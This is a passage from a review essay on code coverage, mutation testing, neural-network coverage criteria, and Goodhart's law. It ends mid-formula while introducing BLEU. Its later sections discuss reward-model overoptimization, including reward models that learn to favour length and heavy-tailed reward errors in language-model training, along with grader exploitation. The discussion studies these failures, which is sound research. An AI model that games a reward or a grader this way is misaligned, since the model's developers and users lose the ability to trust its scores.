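Field data can overstate the benefit of coverage as well as hide it. Ahmed and colleagues consider the possibility that good developers write both better code and more tests, in which case covered code would need fewer fixes even if the tests never found a bug. They think it more likely that tests expose bugs, which developers then fix before release. That is plausible, but their averages combine 49 projects, and careful teams may differ from careless ones in many ways besides testing. The SAP HANA study has the same weakness. It suggests that enforcing high coverage goals can reduce defects, but its data show only where the bugs were, not what would have happened under a different policy.

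Complex changes may also be harder to test and more likely to contain mistakes, which would make low coverage look more harmful than it is. Schulte, Fraser and Herbold (2026), in *Causal Inference for the Effect of Code Coverage on Bug Introduction*, plan to adjust for this in about 20 JavaScript and TypeScript projects. For each code change, they will measure the coverage of the new or modified lines and check whether the change introduced a bug. They will then compare changes with different coverage but similar complexity, type, review and errors during automated checks. They published this plan before they had results, so they could not adjust the method to suit the findings. They expect low coverage to increase the chance of a bug, but by less than a simple comparison would suggest.

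A result from this design would be stronger evidence than a raw correlation, but it would still depend on assumptions about what affects coverage. Schulte and colleagues assume that a developer's experience affects coverage only indirectly, through the complexity of the change and the review it receives. If experienced developers also write more tests, the adjustment will not account for part of the difference that Ahmed and colleagues worried about. The planned variables also do not include a developer's hunch that a piece of code is likely to break.

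### Coverage and mutants in code review

Coverage can be useful even if it doesn't predict how many bugs a program will have, because it shows which lines no test has run. At Google, a code change's author and reviewers can see how much of the changed code the tests cover. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* describes how projects can also choose to see mutants during code review. Google's system creates mutants only in changed lines that the tests run, because the coverage report already shows the other gaps. It then displays some of the mutants that no test detected. The change's author can add a test in response, and a reviewer can ask for one.

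*Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (2021) gives the example of a line that adds text to a buffer. The tests run the line but never check its effect, a gap that a surviving mutant would reveal. The evaluation covered 760,000 code changes and almost 17 million mutants, of which developers saw about 2 million during review. These figures show that the method is practical for a very large company, but not whether its released software has fewer bugs.

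Google does not set a mutation score for developers to reach. According to *Sentinel* (2021), a paper on reducing the work involved in mutation testing, the company does not use the score to measure how effective tests are, because it creates at most one mutant per covered line and the score depends on the full set of mutants. Google uses developers' past feedback to choose mutants that are likely to be useful, and developers can ignore any they consider irrelevant.

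That freedom matters because many mutants are not worth a test. When the system was new, Google's developers judged 85% of the mutants it reported to be unproductive. Detecting some of them would have required tests that check how the code currently works instead of what it is supposed to do. Such tests fail even when someone rewrites the code correctly, which makes the program harder to change. A team with a target mutation score would have had a reason to write them anyway.

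## Experiments that make coverage the goal

In most of the studies so far, researchers measured coverage on tests that somebody had written, generated or drawn at random, and checked whether tests with more coverage detected more faults. A developer who has to reach a coverage target instead changes the tests until coverage goes up. An observed correlation cannot show how this affects fault detection, because the easiest ways to raise coverage may do little to detect faults. For example, a programmer who tries out what real customers do with the shop's discount function will cover both branches and check many prices, whereas a tool built only to maximise coverage can stop after orders of 50 and 200 because those two cover both branches.

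In *To Call, or Not to Call*, Gay points out that a test can cover a method's branches by calling the method directly or by calling another method that uses it. Automated test generators favour indirect calls because these cover a lot of code quickly, so their tests are very different from those people write for the same coverage target.

### Generated tests for safety-critical systems

*The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation* (Gay, Staats and colleagues, 2015) compared tests made to satisfy a coverage criterion with random tests on seven systems. Four came from the avionics company Rockwell Collins: two parts of a cockpit display manager and two of a flight guidance system. The others were a NASA model of a space shuttle docking with the International Space Station and two parts of an infusion pump, which delivers drugs to patients. Each system runs in a loop, reading inputs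 and computing outputs at every step.

The researchers generated the tests with a model checker, a tool that searches through the states a system can reach. For each item a criterion required, the tool found a run of the system that covered it, and that run became a test. Many of the tests were redundant, so the researchers cut them down to small suites with the same coverage. They paired each suite with a random suite with the same number of steps and ran both against up to 250 mutants per system.

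The table gives the median results for MC/DC, the coverage criterion used in aviation, when the tests checked only the system's outputs. The last column gives the MC/DC coverage that a pool of 1,000 random tests could reach.

| System | Mutants detected, generated for MC/DC | Mutants detected, random suite of equal size | MC/DC reached by 1,000 random tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cockpit display, part 1 | 18.6% | 36.0% | 100% |
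| Cockpit display, part 2 | 79.8% | 86.0% | 93% |
| Flight guidance, vertical | 59.3% | 78.2% | 99% |
| Flight guidance, lateral | 79.8% | 93.4% | 100% |
| Shuttle docking | 23.3% | 2.0% | 49% |
| Infusion pump, manager | 31.6% | 11.3% | 49% |
| Infusion pump, alarms | 40.5% | 14.6% | 64% |

On the first cockpit display, the generated suites had 100% MC/DC but detected about half as many mutants as random suites of the same size. Random suites detected more mutants than the generated suites on all four Rockwell Collins systems and far fewer on the other three. Large parts of those three systems become active only under very specific conditions, which random inputs rarely meet. The model checker could find inputs that met these conditions, but its suites still missed more than half of the mutants in those systems.

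### Faults that never reach the output

The generated suites did badly on the avionics systems mainly because the errors they triggered in the program's state often disappeared before reaching an output, which Gay and colleagues call masking. They repeated the comparison with tests that also checked every internal variable. For vertical flight guidance, the generated suites had detected only 59.3% of the mutants when they checked outputs alone. With the internal variables checked too, they detected all of them, slightly more than the 96.4% for random suites.

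Suppose the shop's discount function runs inside a till that shows the price only after someone presses "pay". To satisfy MC/DC for the discount, a generator has to vary the order total and the loyalty card. Pressing "pay" does not add to that coverage, so the generator leaves that input at its default value of false. Every test then ends with a blank screen, so even an order of exactly 100 would not expose the fault.

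The model checker's tests had the same weakness. Most lasted only one or two steps and changed a few inputs, leaving the rest at false or zero. The random tests ran for up to ten steps and varied every input, which gave an error more chances to reach an output.

How a suite reaches its coverage can therefore matter more than how much coverage it has. Gay and colleagues also built suites by keeping only the random tests that increased MC/DC coverage. For vertical flight guidance, these suites reached 99% MC/DC coverage and detected 81.9% of the mutants, while the generated suites reached 100% coverage but detected 59.3%. The two kinds of suite were probably similar in size, because random suites matched to each in size detected similar shares of the mutants (76.6% and 78.2%). Across the avionics systems, choosing random tests by coverage usually gave a small improvement over random suites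 of equal size, much like the improvement Chen and colleagues found when selecting from developers' tests. Choosing by coverage made little difference on the other three systems, where the pool of random tests had low coverage.

A stricter criterion can remove some of the masking. Observable MC/DC requires each condition to affect both its own decision and something the test checks, so the till's tests would have to press "pay". Suites generated for it detected more mutants than random suites of equal size on all seven systems when the tests checked outputs. On the first cockpit display, they detected 90.5% of the mutants, up from 18.6% for ordinary MC/DC. Much of that gain came from larger suites, since random suites of matching size also improved, from 36.0% to 83.5%. Observable MC/DC is also harder to satisfy and takes more resources.

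Mutants may make coverage-directed tests look better than they are, because a mutant is always a change to existing code. Earlier versions of the infusion pump systems had ten real faults between them, and many were omissions, which tests can't cover because the code isn't there. One missing check let the pump start an infusion with an empty drug reservoir. When Gay and colleagues generated MC/DC tests from the faulty version of the pump manager, 1.8% of the tests failed, judged by their outputs, compared with 27.3% of random tests. The generated suites had done better than random ones on the same system's mutants. However, the percentages of failing tests don't show how many distinct faults were found, since a single easily detected fault can make many tests fail.

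Experts on MC/DC advise developers to write tests from the requirements first and then use coverage to look for gaps. Gay and colleagues worry that this depends on the tester's honesty. Once a standard requires a coverage level and a tool can reach it automatically, some developers will generate tests just to meet the requirement.

### A bug that raises coverage

Fuzzers also search for inputs that raise coverage. In firmware, the software built into devices, an input can sometimes raise coverage by breaking the program. Small devices often lack the memory protection found on ordinary computers, so an input that triggers a memory bug can overwrite the address where the program should continue. The program then runs code it could not otherwise reach, and the coverage tool counts that code like any other.

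*FirmReBugger* measures how much one known bug inflates coverage of a thermostat's firmware. Its developers ran the fuzzer Fuzzware for 24 hours, five times on the original firmware and five times on a version with the bug repaired. More than 35% of the original coverage came from exploiting the bug. The developers of another fuzzer, MultiFuzz, found the same problem in 6 of their 23 test programs, and Hoedur's developers had to repair 12 of 37 programs to get meaningful coverage figures.

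The fuzzer found a real bug, so it deserved some of its higher score. But that one bug added far more coverage than hours of ordinary exploration might have, and in a ranking by coverage the fuzzer would appear to have tested the thermostat thoroughly. Fixing known bugs before measuring coverage avoids this problem, although a fuzzer may still find and exploit an unknown one.

### Coverage for neural networks

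*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) extended the idea of coverage to neural networks. A network consists of layers of units, or neurons, each of which combines numbers from the previous layer and passes on a result. Code coverage is of little use here because the program runs the same code on almost every input, and the learned weights determine the answer. In the paper's experiments, a single random input usually covered 100% of the code but less than 10% of the units.

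They proposed neuron coverage, the share of units that at least one test input activates above a threshold *t*:

*NC*(*T*, *t*) = (number of units with output above *t* for some input in *T*) / (number of units).

Coverage depends heavily on the threshold. In a small example from a later paper, four of a network's six units have an output above 0, but only one has an output above 0.75. The same input therefore gives 67% coverage with a threshold of 0 and 17% with a threshold of 0.75.

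Pei and colleagues reasoned that a unit in a neural network that stays inactive during testing is like a line of code no test has run. Suppose one unit responds to noses and another to the colour red, and a network mistakes a clown's face for a car. Ordinary test photographs may never activate both units strongly, so the mistake goes unnoticed. Their tool, DeepXplore, starts with an existing image and repeatedly adjusts it to activate new units and to make similar networks disagree. A disagreement suggests that at least one network is wrong, so people don't have to label every image.

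DeepXplore found thousands of errors in 15 networks. One steering network correctly turned left on a road but turned right, into the guardrail, when the picture was slightly darker. On average, the generated inputs had 34.4% higher neuron coverage than the same number of random ones. These results do not show that increasing coverage exposed the errors, because the tool also searched directly for inputs on which networks disagreed. Pei and colleagues warned that high neuron coverage alone may not reveal many errors.

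*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the faults credited to high coverage in earlier work more likely came from the deliberate search for errors. Other supporters of coverage had shown that adding adversarial examples, inputs altered to fool a network, tends to raise coverage, but this doesn't mean that raising coverage will produce adversarial examples. Neuron coverage can also approach its maximum quickly. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached almost 100%, and reports that further errors remained after that point.

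### Raising neuron coverage directly

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues made coverage an explicit goal and varied how much it counted. They started with two standard adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an image until the network misclassifies it. They added a term that rewards spreading activity evenly across a layer's units, multiplied by a weight *λ*. The attack aims only for misclassification when *λ* is zero, and increasingly favors activating units that would otherwise stay inactive as *λ* rises.

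They made 2,095 test suites of 100 images each for eight networks that recognised digits, recognised objects or steered a car. As *λ* rose, the attacks became less successful:

| Weight on spreading activity (*λ*) | 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attack success | 65% | 53% | 51% | 48% | 43% | 38% | 35% |

Harel-Canada and colleagues also calculated 64 correlations between neuron coverage and attack success, one for each combination of network, attack and threshold. Thirty-three were negative, and only two were strongly positive, both from the same digit network under the same attack. Higher coverage tended to accompany less natural images, according to two automatic measures of image quality.

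In another experiment, the researchers took 300 handwritten digits, 30 of each kind, all of which the network recognised correctly, and altered the images to raise neuron coverage by about 40%. The network classified 45% of the altered images as 8s, up from 10%, so the new suite tested a narrower range of the network's answers despite its higher coverage. Images of 8s activate more units than most other digits, which made pushing every image towards an 8 an easy way to increase coverage.

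The fall from 65% to 35% probably exaggerates the harm done by coverage itself. Adding any second goal to an attack will often make it worse at the first, and the study did not test an irrelevant second goal for comparison. Spreading activity evenly also does not always raise coverage. For one of the steering networks, coverage at a threshold of 0.75 fell by 16% on average. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against using neuron coverage as the only goal when generating tests, though they do not call it useless. The result for the digits supports that warning even if competition between the goals partly explains the attack figures.

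### Retraining on the new inputs

Finding errors in ordinary software is useful because developers can fix them. With a neural network, they usually add the failing inputs to the training data and retrain it. If neuron coverage works like code coverage, retraining on high-coverage inputs should make the network more robust, meaning harder to fool with small changes to its input.

In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained 25 image classifiers and retrained each one three times, once for each of three adversarial attacks, using the images the attack produced. This gave them 100 networks in total. They compared eight coverage criteria with two measures of robustness and found only limited correlation. They did not choose the adversarial images for their coverage, so the study was closer to observing coverage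 than to optimising it.

Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) ran a more direct test in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*. They generated many adversarial images for eight networks, then repeatedly added to the training data the 250 images that raised coverage most. After ten rounds, they had eleven training sets, including the original, with steadily increasing coverage and a network trained on each. Robustness did not improve steadily as coverage rose, and the correlations between coverage and various measures of robustness all fell between −0.4 and 0.4. At thresholds of 0.1 and 0.3, neuron coverage was already 100% on the original training data, so adding images could not raise it.

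Yan and colleagues also compared coverage-guided tools with attacks that follow the network's gradient, which measures how each small change to an image would affect the error. The coverage-guided tools usually made larger and more visible changes. A mistake on a badly distorted image is weak evidence of a fault, as is a program's failure on input it was never meant to handle.

Some results in the same study support coverage-guided tools. Retraining on their images made networks more resistant to the same kinds of alteration, such as blurring, while retraining on gradient-based attacks did not. Likewise, retraining on gradient-based attacks made networks more resistant to those attacks, while retraining on the tools' images did not. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a replication with nine networks and four datasets, confirmed that coverage-guided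 methods were less effective overall. They may still be worth using for errors that gradient-based attacks miss, but that benefit could come from the variety of image changes rather than the coverage score.

### Diversity and newer criteria

All this work relied heavily on artificially altered images. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, studied natural images, using four datasets and five networks. A network may misclassify hundreds of similar images for the same reason, so they grouped similar mistakes and counted each group as one fault. Neuron coverage and its variants did not correlate with the number of faults or with how diverse the images were.

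A measure called geometric diversity did correlate with faults. It uses a separate network to turn each image into a list of numbers describing its features. If the rows of a matrix *V* hold these lists for a set of images *S*, then

*G*(*S*) = det(*VV*ᵀ),

which is the squared volume of the shape the lists span. For two images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1), *G* is 1. If the second image is closer to the first, with features (0.8, 0.6), *G* falls to 0.36, and for two identical images it is 0. The measure doesn't require access to the network under test.

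This study compared sets of existing images and did not generate new ones to increase diversity. It gives a good reason to try geometric diversity instead of neuron coverage, but the new measure could also fail when used as a target. For example, an optimiser might make images from which the network extracts very different features, but which no camera would produce.

Neural Coverage (NLC), a criterion that Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2023, measures how widely the outputs of a layer's units vary and how they vary together, instead of counting the units whose outputs exceed a threshold. It outperformed earlier criteria in its developers' own tests. However, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues argue in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) that it lacks basic properties of a coverage measure.

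Their main example uses a single unit, for which NLC is the variance of its outputs. Two tests with outputs of +10 and −10 give a variance of 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, so coverage falls even though there are more tests. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by ignoring any test that would lower the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. Starting with +5 and −5 gives a final score of 62.5, while starting with +10 and −10 gives 100. In experiments on real networks, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so developers cannot use it to decide when to stop testing.

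Kim and colleagues also object that Yuan and colleagues' evaluation of NLC assumed a more diverse test suite should always have higher coverage. Two of the critics, Kim and Yoo, had earlier helped develop a rival criterion, but the arithmetic in their example is easy to check. The critics accept that NLC could still help guide automatic test generation. Showing that it does would require generating tests and counting the distinct, realistic errors they expose.

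The experiments by Dong, Yan, Harel-Canada, Aghababaeyan and their colleagues used networks that classified images or steered cars, so their results may not carry over to language models. Simple neuron coverage would probably be even easier to raise in a language model, because the model computes each unit's output again for every word or part of a word. One long prompt therefore gives each unit thousands of chances to pass the threshold. A few documents could then give full coverage while testing hardly any of the tasks people use the model for.

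### When raising coverage helps

Raising coverage helped most where the main difficulty was reaching the code, as in the shuttle docking system. On the avionics systems, random tests could already reach nearly all the code, so tests generated to raise coverage could add little. They also lacked the length and variety that made the random tests effective.

A tool that raises coverage also has to preserve the other conditions for detecting a fault. Observable MC/DC is designed to do this, and choosing from varied random tests often happens to do it. Neither method helps if the tests' expected answers are wrong, as they often were when language models wrote tests from buggy code.

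Activating a neuron does not necessarily test what it does, so neuron coverage differs from code coverage. When a test runs a new statement in a program, it carries out an operation that no earlier test did. A neuron often responds to a mixture of features and works together with many others, so activating it once leaves most of these combinations untested. Harel-Canada and colleagues give the example of a driving network with one neuron for vehicles and another for stop signs. A picture of a vehicle and a stop sign activates both neurons, but it does not test how the network responds to a stop sign on an empty road.

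## Why a correlated proxy can fail when it is used to select

A proxy can correlate well with quality and still be a poor way to choose a test suite, a fuzzer or an AI model. This is partly due to probability and can happen even if nobody cheats. The next four worked results show how large the effect is. They assume that the proxy and quality are jointly normally distributed, so both follow bell curves and average quality rises in a straight line with the proxy. Both are measured in standard deviations from their averages, and *r* is the Pearson correlation between them.

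### Picking the better of two

Suppose someone draws two systems at random and picks the one with the higher score. The probability that it really is the better one is

*P* = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π.

This reading of a correlation comes from Dunlap (1994), in *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations*. It gives the following chances:

| Correlation | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
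|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of picking the better system | 50% | 60% | 67% | 80% | 86% | 90% | 96% |

A correlation of 0.8 would delight most researchers in this field, and it still means choosing the worse system one time in five.

The 80% is an average over pairs of systems with small and large gaps on the proxy. If one system leads by *d* standard deviations on the proxy, the chance that it is better is Φ(*rd* / √(2(1 − *r*²))), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*. At *r* = 0.8, that chance is 97% for a lead of two standard deviations, 83% for a lead of one, and only 57% for a lead of 0.2.

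### Picking the best of many

If the proxy and quality are jointly normal with correlation *r*, a candidate *x* standard deviations above average on the proxy is, on average, *rx* standard deviations above average in quality. The candidate with the highest proxy score out of *N* therefore has an expected quality of *r* times the expected maximum of *N* standard normal draws. That maximum has no simple exact formula, but Gwern's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates it for up to 200 draws. For larger *N*, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) approximates it as (0.2069 ln(ln *N*) + 0.942)⁴.

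| Candidates | Winner's expected lead on the proxy | Expected quality at *r* = 0.5 | Expected quality at *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 2.01 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 2.59 |

At *r* = 0.5, the winner among 100 candidates is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean on the proxy but, on average, only 1.25 above it in quality. A candidate of that quality beats about 89% of the others, which is still far from the best of 100. A winner with this proxy score also has about a 7% chance of being below average in quality.

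The gap looks worse in raw points. If the score is quality plus an unrelated error, the share of any lead that reflects quality is *r*², not *r*. Suppose benchmark scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and true ability has one of 5, which makes the correlation 0.5. The top model of 100 scores about 25 points above average, and a little over 6 of those points reflect true ability. If the developers retested it on new tasks whose errors are unrelated to the first set's, they should expect most of the lead to vanish.

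*Photons = Tokens* (2026) uses the same model and concludes that stronger optimisation does not help and only better proxies do. But by its own formula, stronger optimisation does help, because a fixed share of the proxy gain, *r*², is real. The real gain grows slowly, though. Searching a million candidates instead of 100 raises the expected maximum only from 2.5 to about 4.9, while doubling the correlation from 0.5 to 1 would double the real gain with no extra searching.

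### Comparing only the leaders

People choosing an AI model rarely consider the whole market. They compare a few models near the top of a leaderboard, and the correlation there is lower than in the whole population. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the proxy among the selected systems, as a fraction of its value among all systems. The correlation among the selected ones is

*r*′ = *rs* / √(*r*²*s*² + 1 − *r*²).

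For the top tenth of a normal distribution, *s* is about 0.41, so a correlation of 0.8 in the whole population falls to 0.48. The correlation is 0.63 in the top half and 0.38 in the top hundredth. Each extra standard deviation of proxy score still goes with an average gain of 0.8 standard deviations in quality. The correlation falls because the top systems' scores lie close together, while their quality varies around the regression line as much as it does in the whole population. For two systems drawn from the top tenth, the higher scorer is the better one about 65% of the time, compared with 80% for two drawn from the whole population.

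In Gopinath and colleagues' data, Kendall's coefficient falls similarly, from 0.82 for all 232 projects to 0.46 for the 41 with the highest coverage. If the data were normally distributed, selecting those 41 projects would by itself lower the coefficient to nearly 0.6. Range restriction could therefore account for most of the fall, although real coverage figures are not normally distributed.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that when the proxy's errors are normally distributed, the correlation between proxy and quality among the selected items falls to zero as the selected fraction shrinks, though extremely slowly. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this case "benign" because average quality keeps rising while the correlation fades. A buyer with no other information should still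 choose the top scorer, but without much confidence that it is better than the runner-up.

### Chains of proxies

Support for coverage often comes in two steps. Coverage correlates with mutation score, and mutation score correlates with the detection of real faults, so coverage ought to correlate with the detection of real faults. If the two known correlations are *r*₁ and *r*₂, the third can lie anywhere between

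*r*₁*r*₂ − √((1 − *r*₁²)(1 − *r*₂²)) and *r*₁*r*₂ + √((1 − *r*₁²)(1 − *r*₂²)).

With two links of 0.7, the correlation between the ends can be anywhere from −0.02 to 1 (0.49 ± 0.51), so even its sign is uncertain. Cook (2019), in *Nearly parallel is nearly transitive*, explains this by treating a correlation as the cosine of an angle. A correlation of 0.7 corresponds to about 45.6 degrees, and two such angles can add up to about 91 degrees, where the cosine is negative. According to *Correlation is not transitive, in general at least*, two positive links guarantee a positive correlation between the ends only if their squares add up to more than 1. Two links of 0.9 meet this condition and guarantee a correlation of at least 0.62.

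A reader's comment under Giles (2015), *Correlation Isn't Necessarily Transitive*, gives the example of two unrelated quantities with the same spread. Each has a correlation of 0.71 with their sum and zero with the other. Something similar could happen with tests if a suite's mutation score were the sum of two such quantities, how much code it runs and how carefully it checks the results, and the real faults all sat in code that every suite runs. Coverage and the detection of real faults would then each have a correlation of 0.71 with mutation score, but coverage would not predict which suites detect those faults.

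That is close to the worst case. If coverage and real faults were related only through mutation score, their correlation would be the product of the two correlations, 0.49. Those two correlations alone don't determine which case applies, so studies that compare coverage with real faults directly deserve more weight than any inference that goes through mutation score.

### Goodhart's law and its four types

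In the four worked results, people choose among candidates that already exist, whereas Goodhart's law is mainly about what happens when people try to change the metric's value. Charles Goodhart, an economist writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the better-known version in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Her version is easier to remember but less accurate, because it leaves out Goodhart's "tend to" and so doesn't allow for exceptions such as the benign case.

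Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways for the relationship to fail: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart is the shrinkage seen when picking the best of 100. Picking the test suite with the highest coverage also selects for anything that raises coverage without detecting faults, like the Jaxen test that checked nothing. This happens with any inexact metric. It is also the mildest type, because the suite with the highest coverage is still the best bet. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that this type does not feel like what the original law was about. That seems right, since the proxy's relationship to quality does not collapse.

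In the extremal type, selection reaches a region where the old relationship no longer holds. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to the difference between interpolating and extrapolating, and notes that it is harder to anticipate than the regressional type. For example, some of the firmware fuzzers' very high coverage came from triggering a memory bug instead of exploring more of the program. Manheim and Garrabrant also include simpler mistakes, such as fitting a straight line to a curve and trusting it outside the data. Such a line can overstate or understate the value of a higher score. Andrews and colleagues found that hard faults turned up mainly at very high coverage, so a line fitted to poorly covered programs could make the last few percentage points look less useful than they are.

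Causal Goodhart arises when someone intervenes to change the metric instead of using it to choose among existing options. Careful developers tend to write tests that cover a lot of code and check the results properly. If a manager orders higher coverage, developers can raise it without becoming more careful, or can remove untested files from the coverage report. Gay and colleagues' avionics experiment comes close to comparing choosing and intervening directly. For vertical flight guidance, suites picked from random tests for their MC/DC coverage detected far more mutants than suites that a tool generated to reach about the same coverage. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how the same problem could arise with a language model. Informative answers tend to be long, so an automatic scorer may learn to reward length, and optimising for its score then produces longer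 answers that are no better.

The adversarial type needs a second party with goals of its own. Suppose a company pays a contractor a bonus for 90% coverage. The easiest way to earn it is to generate tests with no assertions, and the company ends up with a worse suite than if it had never offered the bonus. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a story, possibly untrue, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. Even without a bonus, contractors who know that clients choose by coverage can offer whichever high-coverage suites took the least work.

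The critic also considers "adversarial" too broad a category, and it does overlap heavily with the causal type, since the contractor's tests and the manager's might be identical. The distinction still helps in choosing a remedy, because a manager who understands the problem can stop causing it, whereas understanding it can help a contractor exploit it.

### When the highest scores are mostly error

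Correlation also does not measure how often a proxy makes very large errors, so two proxies can have the same correlation with quality but behave in opposite ways under strong selection.

The scores from two hypothetical coverage tools each have a correlation of 0.70 with test suite quality. The first tool's errors are normally distributed. The second tool measures 99% of suites perfectly, but a bug inflates the scores of the other 1%, chosen at random, by between 6 and 14 standard deviations of quality. The table shows the average quality of the suites selected using each tool.

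| Suites selected | Tool with normal errors | Tool with rare, huge errors |
|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Top 10% | 1.23 | 1.62 |
| Top 2% | 1.69 | 1.33 |
| Top 1% | 1.87 | 0 |

The second tool is better under mild selection. But every suite in the top 1% is there because of the bug, so their average quality is the same as that of suites picked at random. The coverage tool that counted 18 quintillion runs of one SQLite branch shows that huge errors do occur.

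*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general results of this kind. It models the score as quality plus error and shows that the effect of a rising cut-off on average quality depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Height is not heavy-tailed, so if the heights of two strangers add up to four metres, both are probably tall. Wealth is heavy-tailed, so if their fortunes add up to ten billion dollars, one is probably a billionaire and the other is not.

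Kwa and colleagues show that if the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the average quality of the selected candidates eventually returns to the population average as selection becomes stricter. If the error is independent and its tail is thin enough, and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the selected candidates rises without limit.

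Kwa and colleagues were studying a common way of training language models, in which a reward model (a network trained to predict human ratings) scores the answers and a penalty discourages the language model from straying far from its starting point. The penalty fails when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. If one answer in a thousand gets a false reward of 10,000, the average reward rises by 10 even though the other answers are unchanged. When Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, the rewards looked light-tailed, which suggests that the errors are too. Yet *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* had measured a decline in quality under strong optimisation. Kwa and colleagues think this decline probably occurs because error and quality are not independent.

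It matters a great deal whether the errors are independent of quality. In one of their examples, the score is exact for very good and very bad candidates but has large, normally distributed errors for those within one standard deviation of average. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Even so, the highest scores go almost entirely to mediocre candidates, because only they can get a large positive error.

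El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish between a weak Goodhart's law, where further selection is useless, and a strong one, where it does harm. They get the weak law when quality has a maximum and errors follow an exponential distribution. Average quality then rises and levels off as selection tightens. If the errors instead follow a power law, which has a heavy tail, average quality rises and then falls back to the population average, and along the way the correlation between score and quality among the top scorers turns negative. If quality has a heavier tail than the error, the proxy is excellent under extreme selection, because the highest scores come from exceptional candidates. They also construct a case where the worst candidates have the heaviest-tailed errors and selection makes average quality fall without limit.

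In their simulation of a recommendation system, a measure that correlated strongly with user satisfaction still selected a poor setting. They scored 100,000 settings of an algorithm that suggests content to a user, with a measure that underestimated how strongly past suggestions shape the user's tastes. The measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's real satisfaction. The setting with the highest measured score gave a real satisfaction of 986, while the best setting gave 56,539.

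As a rough guide for thick-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest selecting at least a fraction √(1/*r*² − 1) of the candidates, which is about half at *r* = 0.9 and 14% at *r* = 0.99. Hardly any proxy in software testing would be fit for choosing a winner if this limit applied everywhere, but it can be much too strict. In one of their examples, where quality also had a thick tail, the guide would set the limit at one in 256, but the harm began only when selecting about one in four million. The effect of selection also depends on more than the weight of the error's tail. Majka and El-Mhamdi found a case with dependent errors in which quality fell faster when the error's tail was lighter.

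### When optimising a proxy is safe

A proxy is safest for choosing among candidates that already exist and that nobody made with the proxy in mind, which rules out the causal and adversarial types of failure. The proxy's errors should also be modest and unrelated to quality. A developer who uses coverage to choose among colleagues' old test suites may well meet these conditions, but one who asks a tool to raise coverage does not.

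Mild selection needs weaker assumptions than strong selection. The faulty coverage tool was the better of the two for finding the top tenth but useless for finding the top hundredth. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a more formal version of this for AI agents, called Goldilocks' Law. According to this law, given even limited information about the true goal, some proxy will improve on present performance, provided the agent's capabilities are constrained enough. The theorem does not give developers a practical way to find that proxy.

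The most useful precaution is to check the items that the proxy selects. Anyone who read a few of the suites in the faulty tool's top 1% would quickly see that they were ordinary, whereas a random sample of all suites would probably miss the bug. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states more generally that designers need to validate a proxy under the selection and interventions it will guide. For a coverage target, that means measuring the faults detected by suites that people wrote to meet the target, rather than suites that happened to reach it.

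Selecting the top scorers can fail even when the score is capped. Coverage and most benchmark scores stop at 100%, which limits the size of any error. But if 1% of candidates deserve full marks and another 2% get them by exploiting a weak grader, two thirds of the perfect scores are false, and no higher cut-off can separate them from the real ones.

These statistical models are simplified by assuming that scores follow a bell curve and that quality is a single number. Real scores often bunch near 0 or 100%, and a test suite that is good at catching crashes may be bad at catching wrong prices. A correlation with a yes/no outcome, such as detecting one particular bug, has a maximum below 1, so it cannot be used directly in the formulas. Researchers also have to estimate *r*, sometimes from as few as 13 AI models.

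The models of selection also take the population of candidates as fixed. Once developers know which score is used for selection, they make new candidates to score well on it, and the correlation measured on the old candidates may no longer apply.

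## Automatic text metrics and AI judges compared with human ratings

WMT, an annual machine translation conference, has run a contest for automatic metrics since 2007. Researchers submit programs that score translations, and the organisers compare the scores with human ratings of many of the same translations. Each contest uses new systems and new human ratings, so the results help show whether a metric keeps working as the systems it scores change.

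### Counting shared word sequences

BLEU, a metric from 2002, compares a machine translation with a reference, which is normally a translation by a person. It counts how many of the machine's word sequences, from single words to runs of four, also occur in the reference. If *p*ₙ is the share of *n*-word sequences that match, then

BLEU = *B* × (*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃*p*₄)^(1/4),

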